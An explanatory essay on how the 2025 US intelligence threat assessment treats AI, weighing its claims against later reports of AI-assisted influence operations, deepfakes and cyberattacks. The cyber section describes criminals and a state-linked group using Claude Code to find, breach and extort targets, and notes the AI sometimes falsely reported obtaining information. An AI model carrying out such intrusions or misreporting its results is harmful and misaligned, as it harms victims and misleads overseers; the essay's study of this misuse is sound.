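# Tulsi Gabbard's 2025 threat assessment on AI in influence operations, cyberattacks and weapons

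## What is the Annual Threat Assessment, and how much of the 2025 edition is about AI?

The Annual Threat Assessment is the yearly public report in which US intelligence agencies jointly describe the dangers they see facing the country. Tulsi Gabbard presented the 2025 edition to the Senate on 25 March 2025 and to the House of Representatives the next day. As Director of National Intelligence, she then headed the 18 organisations of the US Intelligence Community. Her office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), published the text as the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025). Most of its thirty or so pages concern drug cartels, terrorists, and the military, cyber and economic activities of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Fourteen sentences are about AI, including one about large language models (AI systems trained on text that can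 write, translate and program) that does not contain the term "AI".

"Gabbard's assessment" of AI could refer to three texts: the agencies' report, the opening statement she prepared for the Senate, and the opening statement she delivered to the House. Nearly everything of substance on AI is in the report, and her two statements mention it once each.

### The law, the authors and the time frame

Congress made the report a legal requirement in December 2020, through Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. The provision, which appears in the U.S. Code as "Annual reports on worldwide threats", requires the Director, in coordination with the heads of the agencies, to submit an assessment to the intelligence and armed services committees by the first Monday of February each year. The report must be unclassified, though the Director may add a classified annex only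 to protect intelligence sources and methods. The committees may also call the Director to testify in public, followed by a closed session for anything that must stay secret.

ODNI missed the 2025 deadline, which was the first Monday of February (3 February). The report draws on information available as of 18 March.

The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts, prepared the report with all the intelligence agencies, other parts of the government, and foreign and outside experts. The foreword calls it the Intelligence Community's "official, coordinated evaluation", meaning that the agencies worked through the text together and its judgments belong to them collectively. Because the Council also offers policymakers more information in a classified setting, the absence of a topic from the public report is weak evidence about what the agencies knew or believed. They may have chosen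 not to discuss it publicly.

In its introduction, ODNI limits the assessment to the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year", but allows for cases where early attention might prevent something worse later. One of the main AI judgments concerns China's aims for 2030, well beyond that period. Later events can test only the forecasts about AI. The other AI statements describe what had already happened by March 2025, though later evidence could still confirm or correct them.

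### How sure the agencies were

Intelligence analysts use a fixed vocabulary, known as estimative language, to state how likely a judgment is to be true. The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which ties two parallel sets of terms to ranges of probability:

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
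| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable, probably |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain, almost certainly | nearly certain |

The agencies write that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. On the official scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of 95 to 99 percent. That probability applies only to the existence of the strategy, and the agencies do not estimate how likely it is to succeed.

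Three sentences later, the assessment says that the Chinese military "probably" plans to use large language models for deception, fake news, false personas and attacks on networks. "Probably" means a 55 to 80 percent chance. This judgment, too, is about intention, so it could be true even if the Chinese military had done none of these things by March 2025.

The percentages are probably best treated as approximate. The directive strongly encourages analysts to keep to one set of terms and requires a disclaimer if they mix the two. The 2025 assessment uses "almost certainly", from the first set, and "probably", from the second, in a single paragraph without a disclaimer. Elsewhere it uses "most likely", which is in neither set. The wording is still intelligible because the two sets cover the same ranges, but the mixing suggests that nobody was applying the table very rigorously. A former analyst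 who reports having written and edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used the directive's framework. It seems safest to read "almost certainly" as a claim the agencies would have been very surprised to see fail, and "probably" as a claim they thought more likely than not.

The directive also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the judgment, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. An analyst can therefore call something likely on the basis of little evidence. The 2025 assessment gives no confidence levels and cites no sources for its AI judgments, so readers cannot tell whether its sentence on the Chinese military's plans rests on material such as stolen documents or articles in Chinese military journals.

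Only four of the fourteen sentences about AI contain a word that marks the claim as an estimate. The other ten are stated as fact, such as the claim that Chinese companies already lead the world in certain technologies.

### Where AI appears in the report

The assessment is organized by actor. Non-state groups come first, starting with foreign drug traffickers, followed by Islamist terrorists and then other criminals, including ransomware gangs and human traffickers. Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate hearing, said drug traffickers had never headed the list before, according to the transcript in Rev's *Leaked War Texts Hearing Day 1*. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea follow in that order, and a short final chapter covers cooperation among the four.

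The assessment has no chapter on technology. The sections on China and Russia each have a subsection headed "Technology", but those on Iran and North Korea do not. The abbreviation "AI" appears fifteen times, and the full phrase "artificial intelligence" does not appear. Ten of the mentions are in the China section, seven of them in the Technology subsection and three in the subsection on "malign influence", ODNI's term for covert or deceptive efforts to sway opinion in other countries. The other five are in Russia's Technology subsection. The sections on non-state actors, Iran, North Korea and cooperation among the four states do not use the term.

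Eight of the fifteen mentions concern AI as a field of competition between states, four concern influence operations, and three concern Russia's use of AI in military operations and beyond. This sorting is a little rough, because one of the sentences on Chinese competition also lists "intelligent weapons" among the things China wants AI for. The sentence on the Chinese military's plans for language models is not counted among the fifteen and concerns both influence and cyber operations.

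Because the assessment is arranged by actor, some of its statements about AI are in unexpected places. The agencies' statement that Russia makes deepfakes (AI-made video, sound or images that pass for recordings of real people or events) is in Russia's Technology subsection, and the subsection on Russian malign influence doesn't mention AI. The judgment about the Chinese military and language models is also under Technology, away from the pages on Chinese influence and cyber operations.

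Because the report is organized by actor, it has no natural place for a general judgment about AI. An analyst who thought that cheap, capable models would help many kinds of attackers would have had to put the point in one actor's chapter or leave it out. The chapter on non-state groups covers other technologies: basic laboratory equipment for making fentanyl, digital currencies for laundering money, and ransomware. It refers to "enabling technologies" in general terms, without listing AI as one of them.

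### AI as national competition

The assessment covers AI most fully in its pages on China's technology policy. ODNI describes a government that directs both its own agencies and private companies towards making China a science and technology "superpower" and surpassing the United States. AI is one of five priority fields, along with advanced energy, biotechnology, quantum information science and semiconductors. Beijing is putting hundreds of billions of dollars into priority technologies, including AI, microelectronics and biotechnology, but the agencies give no figure for AI alone. They add that China speeds its progress by legal and illegal means, including investment, recruitment of foreign talent, international research projects, theft of intellectual property, hacking and evasion of sanctions.

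The agencies judge that China aims to displace the United States as the "most influential AI power" by 2030, but they do not define that term. It could mean the country that builds the best models, has its models used in the most places, writes the technical standards or supplies the hardware, and these could be different countries. The word "displace" implies that the United States held the position in March 2025. Without a measure, it will be hard to tell in 2030 whether China has reached the goal.

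As evidence of China's momentum in AI, the 2025 Annual Threat Assessment cites a "boom in generative AI" (AI that produces text, images, sound or video), with a large number of Chinese models appearing in quick succession. It names no model or company. The uses it says China has in mind include smart cities, health care, scientific research, mass surveillance and weapons. It also says Chinese firms are already world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analysis and surveillance technology. This is the passage's most definite claim about present capability, but it covers only technologies used mostly to recognise and track people, not the large language models that make up much of the generative boom.

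The passage on the 2030 goal leaves out an obvious constraint, which is that training large models takes many advanced chips. Two paragraphs later, the same subsection describes China's difficulties in making them. Chinese producers have reached the 7-nanometre class with older lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), but the agencies expect them to struggle with quality and volume without the newest equipment. The Annual Threat Assessment connects these chips with cryptocurrency mining and mobile phones but not with AI, so readers have to work out for themselves that the manufacturing problems bear on the 2030 goal. A fuller assessment would have made that connection and given some view of the odds of reaching the goal.

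AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions under which countries develop and use the technology, comes up twice. China has announced initiatives to win international support for its vision of AI governance. Russia wants to align its work on AI development and governance with China and the BRICS group (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members), partly to reduce Western influence. The agencies do not explain what China's vision is or how it would harm the United States if other countries adopted it. In much of the material on competition, they likewise note that a rival is strong or ambitious in AI and leave readers to infer the threat.

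### What Gabbard herself said

Gabbard (2025) mentioned AI only once in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*, her text for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. It was the first item in a list of industries in which China "aims to compete", followed by older types of semiconductor, biomanufacturing and genetic sequencing, and medical and pharmaceutical supplies. She left out the 2030 goal, the language models and the deepfakes, and did not discuss foreign influence operations at all.

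One other sentence in the Senate text could be taken for a remark about AI. Near the beginning, Gabbard said that even "the traditionally weakest of actors" can acquire new capabilities from "available advanced technologies", and that this makes the threats more complex and serious. She did not name the technologies. The description fits AI, but it also fits small drones, commercial satellite images and encrypted messaging, so the sentence is a general remark about the spread of technology rather than a specific warning about AI. The transcript from Rev shows that she delivered both this sentence and the list of industries at the hearing much as she had prepared them.

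A day later, in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to the HPSCI* (the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence), Gabbard (2025) kept the list of industries, which began with AI, but dropped the remark about weak actors. She also dropped a passage on how state subsidies and low costs had given China a leading position in many of those industries. She still said that jihadist groups were using "new technology and tactics" to recruit and that cyber criminals were exploiting "available technologies", again without naming any specific ones. Most of what she added concerned the Signal affair, in which senior officials had discussed an imminent strike in Yemen in a group chat that included a journalist.

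She went slightly further when Senator Todd Young asked her about China's technology plans. According to CNN's transcript, *Senate Select Intelligence Committee Hearing To Examine Worldwide Threats* (2025), she replied that China was experiencing a boom in generative AI and "competing very heavily" with American capabilities, and that she expected it to use AI across every sector of society. Her remark about the boom comes almost word for word from the report.

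Gabbard helped set the report's scope. She told Senator Angus King at the same hearing that she had directed her staff to concentrate on "the most extreme and critical national security threats", though she did not connect that instruction with the treatment of AI. She introduced her testimony on both days as the collective assessment of the 18 agencies, so the claims about China's 2030 strategy, the Chinese military's language models and Russia's deepfakes are best attributed to those agencies, in a report that Gabbard approved and presented. The only claims that can be attributed to her personally are that China competes with the United States in AI, that its generative AI is booming, and that it will use the technology widely.

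## What did it say about AI in foreign influence operations, and has that held up?

ODNI made four statements about AI in foreign influence operations, three on China and one on Russia. Two are estimates of what China intends or will do, and the other two describe things the agencies believed had already happened.

| Statement | Stated likelihood | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese military "probably plans" to use language models for deception, fake news and imitated personas | "probably" (55–80%) | Intention |
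| China's government is "likely to feel emboldened" to step up its malign influence over the next few years, especially as it "fields AI" to make its operations more capable and harder to spot | "likely" (55–80%) | Forecast |
| Pro-China online actors used AI-made news anchors and profile pictures in 2024 to sow division over drugs, immigration and abortion | None, stated as fact | Past event |
| Russia uses AI to make "highly-capable deepfakes" for misinformation and influence operations | None, stated as fact | Current activity |

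The word "likely" in the statement about Beijing applies to how bold Chinese leaders will feel. The agencies assume that China will use AI in influence operations.

The agencies give no view on whether AI-made material persuades anyone. They also describe Iran's influence operations without mentioning AI. Their example is from June 2024, when someone working for Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into an email account to target Donald Trump's campaign, and the Guards then tried to get journalists to publish stolen material. But there was already public evidence that Iran was using AI. In August 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shut down accounts belonging to a likely Iranian operation. The operators later came back, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025). They wrote prompts in Persian and got back batches of about a dozen tweets in English or Spanish, on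 subjects such as Scottish independence and US immigration policy.

### What AI changes in an influence operation

Generative AI can help an influence operation produce content, write fluently in the audience's language, create accounts that appear to belong to real people, decide whom to target, and avoid getting caught.

Influence operations used to need many people to produce their content. Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 working on the 2016 US election, and at its peak it published almost 1,000 pieces a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, provide the best measurement of what happens when a real operation switches to AI. They studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site that the BBC and Clemson University exposed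 in December 2023 as part of a Russian operation. Until 20 September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles word for word from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT. Then they began feeding articles from Fox News and Russian state media to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and telling it to rewrite them with a particular slant. In one leaked instruction, they asked for a cynical tone about the US government and NATO.

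The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the switch to AI. Wack and colleagues used the site's busier months as the baseline, because output had dropped shortly before the switch and comparing against those weeks would have exaggerated the effect. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time. Copying and pasting already took little effort, so part of the gain probably came from having more usable source material, since AI could translate Russian articles and add the desired slant to mainstream ones. Articles also covered a wider mix of topics, and the site wrote more about guns and crime, even after the researchers allowed for its coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

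Operators also use AI to translate outside news sites. Chinese operators wrote prompts in Chinese and posted the results in English and Urdu, which removes the clumsy language that once gave many foreign accounts away. Operators also use AI to create fake personas. In a Chinese operation that OpenAI calls Uncle Spam, operators invented American military veterans who opposed the Trump administration and had ChatGPT draw a "Veterans for Justice" logo for one profile.

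For targeting, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) predicted that operators would use AI to test messages at a larger scale than before, trying them on one platform before spreading them to others. The documented uses are a bit more basic. DC Weekly's operators had a model score possible source articles for importance, and the Uncle Spam operators asked a model for code to collect user profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky.

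AI can make an influence operation both harder and easier to detect. Anyone can find copied text with a search engine, but searches for DC Weekly's AI-rewritten articles turned up nothing. However, some of those articles still contained notes from the model that revealed its instructions. The consistent style of AI personas may also help investigators find them, according to *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025). And the company that runs a commercial model can see how operators use it. One Chinese network asked ChatGPT to write its internal performance review, which described step by step how the staff had set up the operation.

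### The Chinese military's plans

There is decent public evidence that people in the Chinese military want to use AI this way. Military researchers have written about it since at least 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a paper for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats. They hoped to produce fake content more efficiently, react to users' moods in real time and run fake grassroots campaigns over long periods. Some worried that Western models would bring Western biases. Their articles make the agencies' "probably" look reasonable, though they don't amount to an approved plan.

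Haver (2025), *Artificial Eyes*, a study from the security company Recorded Future, provides less direct evidence. It examined Chinese military newspapers, research papers, patents and purchasing records, and found that the military had designed tools based on language models, had likely bought some, and had very likely adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek soon after their release in early 2025. The tools were for intelligence work, such as summarising foreign websites and processing satellite images. The study discusses deception mainly as something the Chinese military fears from foreign spies, though Haver notes that Chinese counterintelligence could do the same to others. Because the study was about intelligence, the absence of propaganda tools is only weak evidence against the agencies' judgment. The study does show that the military had suitable models and people who could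 adapt them.

Internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with close ties to the country's security services and military, come closer to what the agencies described. They were leaked to researchers at Vanderbilt University, who described them in August 2025. According to the documents, the company combines social media data with generative AI to create personas that can adapt their messages to particular people. It allegedly used these personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and against opponents of Hong Kong's national security law. It had also built profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders.

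Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reported that its journalists could not verify the documents, which the researchers had not released, and that GoLaxy denied the claims. Even if the documents are genuine, a profile of a member of Congress shows only that the company gathered information, not that it sent that person anything. Haver warns that companies selling AI tools for intelligence have a reason to exaggerate how well the tools work, and sellers of propaganda tools probably do too.

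None of the Chinese operators in OpenAI's influence cases was clearly from the military. One user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, a claim OpenAI could not confirm. Later cases appeared to involve the police and a private company working for provincial governments. Chinese operators do use language models for fake news and false personas, as the agencies expected the military to do, but the public evidence points mostly to civilian bodies and contractors. The agencies' judgment about the military is still plausible but unconfirmed.

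### Beijing's use of AI to expand influence and avoid detection

OpenAI reported new Chinese influence operations in June 2025, October 2025 and June 2026. These reports fit the forecast, but they don't show that Beijing used malign influence more regularly than before, because the number of operations a company catches also depends on how hard it looks. Outsiders also have no good way to measure how emboldened Chinese leaders feel.

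The claim about avoiding detection is easier to check. Meta, which owns Facebook, noted in 2022 that the group behind Uncle Spam tended to post during Chinese working hours. By 2025 its operators were asking ChatGPT for the best times to post, possibly in response. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a more deliberate effort, in which operators from a Chinese technology company had ChatGPT edit reports on how to build believable everyday personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts and separate the accounts' activity so that the platform would not notice they were coordinated. They also asked for code to automate logins across several platforms.

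The results were often poor. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, covers a Chinese operation that OpenAI named Nine-emdash Line, after China's maritime claims and the long dashes in the operation's posts. Many of its accounts had stock photos or default usernames, and the Philippine news site Philstar independently found part of the network. Such reports are a biased sample because they leave out operations that avoid detection.

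OpenAI also cannot see what operators do with models they run themselves. The company writes that China's strategy for what one user called "cyber special operations" relies on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The operators who use ChatGPT may therefore be the less careful or less important ones.

### AI-made news anchors and profile pictures

The agencies' account of what pro-China actors did in 2024 has held up well, although they do not name the network responsible. Hanhijärvi describes similar activity by Spamouflage, a network guided by China's Ministry of Public Security that has run thousands of fake accounts since 2017. It shared videos with AI-made news anchors in campaigns against Taiwanese officials and used AI-made images and personas to pose as American voters before the 2022 and 2024 elections. This supports the agencies'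 account of both techniques, though Hanhijärvi links the anchors to the Taiwan campaigns rather than to arguments among Americans.

Chinese operators kept working on some of the same subjects. In 2025, the people behind an operation called Nine-emdash Line wrote posts about the US fentanyl crisis and asked ChatGPT how to get others to post under #MyImmigrantStory, an established hashtag. OpenAI rated the operation's impact as low.

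### Russian deepfakes

Russia's use of deepfakes is also well documented. In 2024, pro-Russian accounts spread a fake recording in which former president Barack Obama appeared to blame Democrats for the attempt to assassinate Trump. A Russian operation known as Matryoshka made videos of fake experts repeating Russian claims about Ukraine, and other videos that imitated real news organisations.

The phrase "highly-capable" is harder to defend, because the agencies never explain it. It could mean that the fakes look real, that they fool people, or that they change what people think. Hanhijärvi rates most of the images used for Russia's fake journalists and social media profiles as medium to low in quality, but that rating doesn't cover the videos. Ukraine's government has taken the threat more seriously. According to *Countering AI-powered disinformation through national regulation*, it considers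 "real-time" deepfakes, which change a face or voice during a live conversation, the most dangerous kind that Russian propagandists spread. Ukraine has more experience of Russian propaganda than almost anyone, but it also has a strong interest in warning others about it.

Stop News, a Russian operation that targeted audiences in Africa and Britain, shows how much work can go into AI video for little result. Its operators asked ChatGPT for a script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a video prompt for each piece, apparently for another company's video model. They then had ChatGPT translate the script into French. A caption in one finished video had a grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, which suggests that nobody who knew French well had checked it. Other videos featured an AI-made newsreader, and the most popular of these on TikTok got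 63,300 views.

The agencies singled out deepfakes, and so also left out text, the best-measured Russian use of AI. DC Weekly had been public knowledge for more than a year when the assessment came out. A newer tactic is aimed at chatbots. The Pravda network, a group of more than 200 Russian-linked sites, publishes thousands of articles a day that have little appeal for human readers, and chatbots have cited them as sources. It's hard to prove that this is the network's purpose, but it would explain why the sites publish so much.

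### Does AI make influence operations more effective?

OpenAI rates each operation from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. A category 1 operation stays on one platform and doesn't spread. A category 2 operation is active on several platforms but hardly reaches real communities, while a category 3 operation is active on several platforms and gets engagement on several of them.

| Operation and likely origin | Reported | What the operators made with ChatGPT | Response | Rating |
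|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review, China | June 2025 | Posts and replies about Taiwan, a Pakistani activist and US aid | 25,000 likes on two TikTok videos, possibly fake | Low 3 at most |
| Uncle Spam, China | June 2025 | Posts on both sides of the US tariff debate | Few or no likes on most posts | 2 |
| Helgoland Bite, Russia | June 2025 | German posts supporting the AfD party | 1,755 Telegram subscribers, 27,000 X followers | High 2 |
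| STORM-2035, Iran | June 2025 | Tweets from supposed local residents | Typically 150–350 views and no likes | 1 |
| Stop News, Russia | October 2025 | Articles, video scripts and video prompts | 105 likes per TikTok video on average | 2 |
| Nine-emdash Line, China | October 2025 | Posts on the South China Sea and Hong Kong activists | Little or none | 2 |
| Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs, China | June 2026 | Comments and images on electricity prices and US technology policy | Little or none | 1 |

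Even the modest audience figures for Sneer Review, the highest-rated of these operations, are doubtful. The operators generated 220 comments for a TikTok video attacking the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch, and the video displayed 199 comments in total, so most of its apparent audience was probably the operation itself.

OpenAI has an interest in how people see these cases, because the Chinese campaigns of 2026 opposed the construction of AI data centres in the United States, and fake accounts linked to one of them spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT data. The company had good reason to make the threat sound serious, and its report does stress the intentions behind the campaigns. This makes it more believable that the report gave their impact the lowest possible rating.

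Some experts nevertheless think AI is transforming influence operations. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, said in August 2025 that operators could now create and deliver content with a speed, scale and efficiency that nobody had seen before. *IO Factory* (2026) makes the related argument that AI turns occasional bursts of propaganda into systems that can keep going. But it tests this in a simulation, which cannot show how real audiences would respond.

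Experiments on persuasion further support this view. In one study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after talking with an AI system, compared with 9 points after talking with another person. Larger models also tend to be more persuasive. If these results carry over to politics, an operation that can hold thousands of private conversations at once might have an effect that mass posting never had.

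The evidence from actual operations mostly suggests that AI has made them cheaper rather than more effective. Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from DC Weekly, a propaganda site, using ten from before it adopted AI and ten from after. Both sets made readers agree more with the articles' main claims. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The operators therefore got much more output with no clear change in persuasiveness. The survey could not measure how many people would have come across the articles on their own.

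OpenAI likewise found that operators were mostly adding AI to their existing ways of working, and Hanhijärvi calls it an addition to Russia's toolkit.

These findings can be reconciled. Experiments measure what happens once someone is reading or talking. Most of the operations in the table failed before that point because hardly anyone saw their posts, and a model that writes better tweets can't give a new account followers.

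Likes and views miss some of what these operations are for. DC Weekly used its AI-written articles largely to make the site look like a real newspaper. Its operators then used the site to spread carefully invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, shared that story. The Chinese operators of VAGue Focus, another case from June 2025, posed as journalists and consultants and translated offers of $2,000 an hour for interviews about US economic policy. A single reply from the right official might have mattered more to them than a million views, and OpenAI could not tell whether they got such a reply.

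Lower costs could matter even if each operation stays as ineffective as before, because more people can afford to run one. An investigator at the disinformation-detection company Alethea told Axios that generative AI is already letting more firms sell influence operations. The first results are not very impressive. A marketing company in the Philippines used ChatGPT to produce thousands of comments on the country's politics, and most of those OpenAI found got no response.

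Evidence up to June 2026 suggests that AI has made mass posting much cheaper but not much more effective. It is still largely unknown how effective AI is at holding personal conversations with large numbers of people. The GoLaxy documents describe this approach and the experiments suggest it could work, but nobody has yet published a measurement of a real operation that uses it.

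## What did it say about AI in cyberattacks and weapons?

ODNI's 2025 assessment says almost nothing about AI in cyberattacks. It has separate passages on Chinese, Russian, Iranian, North Korean and criminal hackers, and none of them mentions AI. Its only link between AI and cyberattacks is the phrase "enable attack networks", about the Chinese military, in the pages on technology. On weapons, the assessment briefly describes China and Russia building AI into military equipment. It does not say that AI makes weapons easier to develop, for states or for non-state actors such as terrorists. Other US officials and members of Congress made versions of that claim in 2025 and 2026.

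### The cyber threats in the assessment

| Attackers | What the agencies described |
|---|---|
| China | Volt Typhoon, a campaign to gain footholds in US infrastructure for use in a crisis or war, and Salt Typhoon, which broke into US telecommunications networks |
| Russia | Successful spying on sensitive targets, past attempts to gain footholds in US infrastructure, and experience of combining cyberattacks with military action |
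| Iran | Growing skill, with leaders encouraging hackers to develop their capabilities more aggressively |
| North Korea | Theft of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in cryptocurrency, which helps pay for weapons, and possibly more spying on defence companies |
| Criminals | A ransomware attack in mid-2024 on the largest processor of US healthcare payments, and attacks on water utilities in October 2024 |

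The agencies considered China the most active and persistent of these threats. They wrote that if Beijing expected a major war with the United States, it could consider attacking infrastructure and military systems to slow American decisions, cause panic and obstruct troop movements. As far as the public record shows, Chinese hackers had gained footholds by conventional means, so ODNI could describe the danger fully without mentioning AI.

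The omission matters more for criminals. ODNI describes them preying on "inadequately defended" targets such as hospitals and town governments, and tampering with poorly secured control systems. It suggests that the criminals who attacked water utilities in 2024 may have been copying Russian and Iranian hackers, whose attacks the year before had little effect but drew a lot of publicity. Attacks like these take little skill, so their number depends largely on how many people are able and willing to carry them out. If AI was going to change anything quickly, it was probably the number of such people.

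### What "enable attack networks" could mean

The assessment says the Chinese military "probably plans" to use large language models for deception, fake news, imitating personas and enabling "attack networks". ODNI doesn't explain the last phrase, which isn't a standard term for any kind of operation. It most likely means that language models would help with hacking, for example by writing malicious code or looking for weaknesses in a target's systems. It may be a clumsy version of "network attack", the literal translation of the usual Chinese term for a cyberattack.

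It could also refer to groups of hijacked computers that hackers use to launch attacks, or to networks of fake accounts. The word "attack" does not necessarily mean hacking here, because the other three items in the sentence are all about deceiving people, and ODNI calls one of them "information deception attacks".

Even if the phrase means hacking, it describes only a plan. The agencies did not report that China had used AI in cyberattacks, and they did not say whether language models would let Chinese hackers do anything new or would only save them time.

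The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), one of the 18 agencies behind the assessment, was slightly clearer two months later. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, then its director, wrote in the agency's statement to the House, *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (Kruse, 2025), that states were developing AI to "advance cyber capabilities", among other uses. He did not name any country in that sentence, and he did not mention AI in his passages on Chinese and Russian hacking either.

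### What was public by March 2025, and what followed

Public evidence about hackers' use of AI was already enough to support at least a cautious sentence in the assessment. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as researching targets, fixing code and drafting deceptive emails, though OpenAI thought the models had given them only limited help. A month earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, partly by helping less skilled attackers.

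In August 2025, five months after the assessment came out, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its AI model, Claude, to develop ransomware. The seller had begun advertising it in January, and packages sold for $400 to $1,200 on internet forums. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), the seller could not get the core parts of the software to work without Claude's help.

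Anthropic also disclosed an extortion operation in August. The perpetrator used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The agent looked for vulnerable systems, helped break into them and chose which data to take. It then studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The perpetrator demanded from $75,000 to more than $500,000 and threatened to publish the stolen data, but did not lock the victims out of it.

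Accounts differ on who was responsible. The Japan Times (2025) attributed the operation to "a hacker", while Constantinescu (2025), in *Cybercriminals Exploit Anthropic's AI in Global Extortion Campaign*, blamed "a cybercrime gang". Anthropic's full account, the *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), supports the first version. It describes a cybercriminal motivated by money and concludes that one person with AI can have the impact of a whole team. Anthropic names no individual, group or government. Its reconstruction of the perpetrator's instructions includes a request for replies in Russian, which suggests a Russian speaker but doesn't point to the Russian state. In a separate case, the company describes a Chinese attacker who used Claude in nearly every stage of hacking.

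Anthropic concluded from its cases that AI had lowered the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime. The extortion case is weak evidence for this, because the company calls the perpetrator "sophisticated". It mainly shows a capable criminal attacking more victims in less time. The ransomware seller is a better example, and so are the North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies. Some of them couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could place. ODNI had listed labour sent abroad among the regime's sources of money, but didn't mention that AI might make the scheme easier to expand.

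In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded with a few. The company had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, although it sometimes wrongly reported that it had obtained information. The campaign makes the agencies' judgment that the Chinese military plans to use language models for hacking more plausible, but doesn't confirm it, because Anthropic did not connect the group with the military.

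A year later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. The attacks therefore mainly threaten poorly defended targets like those ODNI described in 2025.

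### AI as part of a weapon

The assessment's comments on AI and weapons concern AI inside military equipment. The agencies list "intelligent weapons" among China's aims for AI but don't define the term, which usually means weapons that can recognise targets or steer themselves with little human control.

ODNI writes that Russia is using "nascent AI applications" on and off the battlefield, and that this will probably improve its tactics in any future conflict with the United States or NATO. The only example given is antidrone equipment that Russia has demonstrated in Ukraine. ODNI does not explain what the AI does, though it presumably helps detect or track drones.

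Kruse writes that drones with AI have been in wide use in Ukraine since 2023, and that states want AI for faster targeting and more independent unmanned vehicles. "Wide use" is hard to reconcile with "nascent" unless most of those drones were Ukrainian, and Kruse doesn't say whether they were.

### Does AI make weapons easier to develop?

The agencies describe chemical and biological weapons programmes in all four rival states without mentioning AI. China most likely has capabilities relevant to such weapons. Russian institutes are researching chemical and biological agents and ways to deliver them, and Russian forces almost certainly continue to use chemicals against Ukrainian troops. Iran very likely wants to keep researching such agents for offensive purposes, and North Korea might use its weapons in a war or a covert attack.

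ODNI reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen relaunched its *Inspire* guide, with instructions for making bombs and placing them on airliners. But it does not suggest that a chatbot might provide similar help. ODNI uses the phrase "low barriers" once, about independent producers entering the fentanyl trade. Gabbard did not name any technology in her remark to the Senate about weak actors and "available advanced technologies."

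AI could in principle help people make weapons in two ways. A language model can explain things to people with little training and help them troubleshoot, which might increase the number of people able to try. Specialised biology and chemistry software can help trained scientists design or analyse molecules, which might improve what they can make. We can learn little about one of these effects from evidence about the other.

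The DIA's statement deals mostly with specialised software, and Kruse does not claim that a chatbot would help a terrorist make a biological weapon. He writes that new open-source biology tools using AI had become available worldwide since the previous year, and that they improve adversaries' capabilities for both chemical and biological applications. He calls these capabilities "dual-use", meaning they have both peaceful and military uses. He also writes that commercial breakthroughs can help "even less capable states and nonstate actors to benefit militarily". That comes close to saying that AI lowers barriers, but the sentence covers emerging technologies in general, including quantum computing and microelectronics.

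People in Washington had made stronger claims before the assessment. Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024) describes a study that the State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI. Gladstone asserted that advanced AI was creating new risks comparable to weapons of mass destruction, and a risk that it would help people make such weapons. The conclusions were Gladstone's, not the department's, but the study shows that the idea had been circulating in government for at least a year when ODNI published its report.

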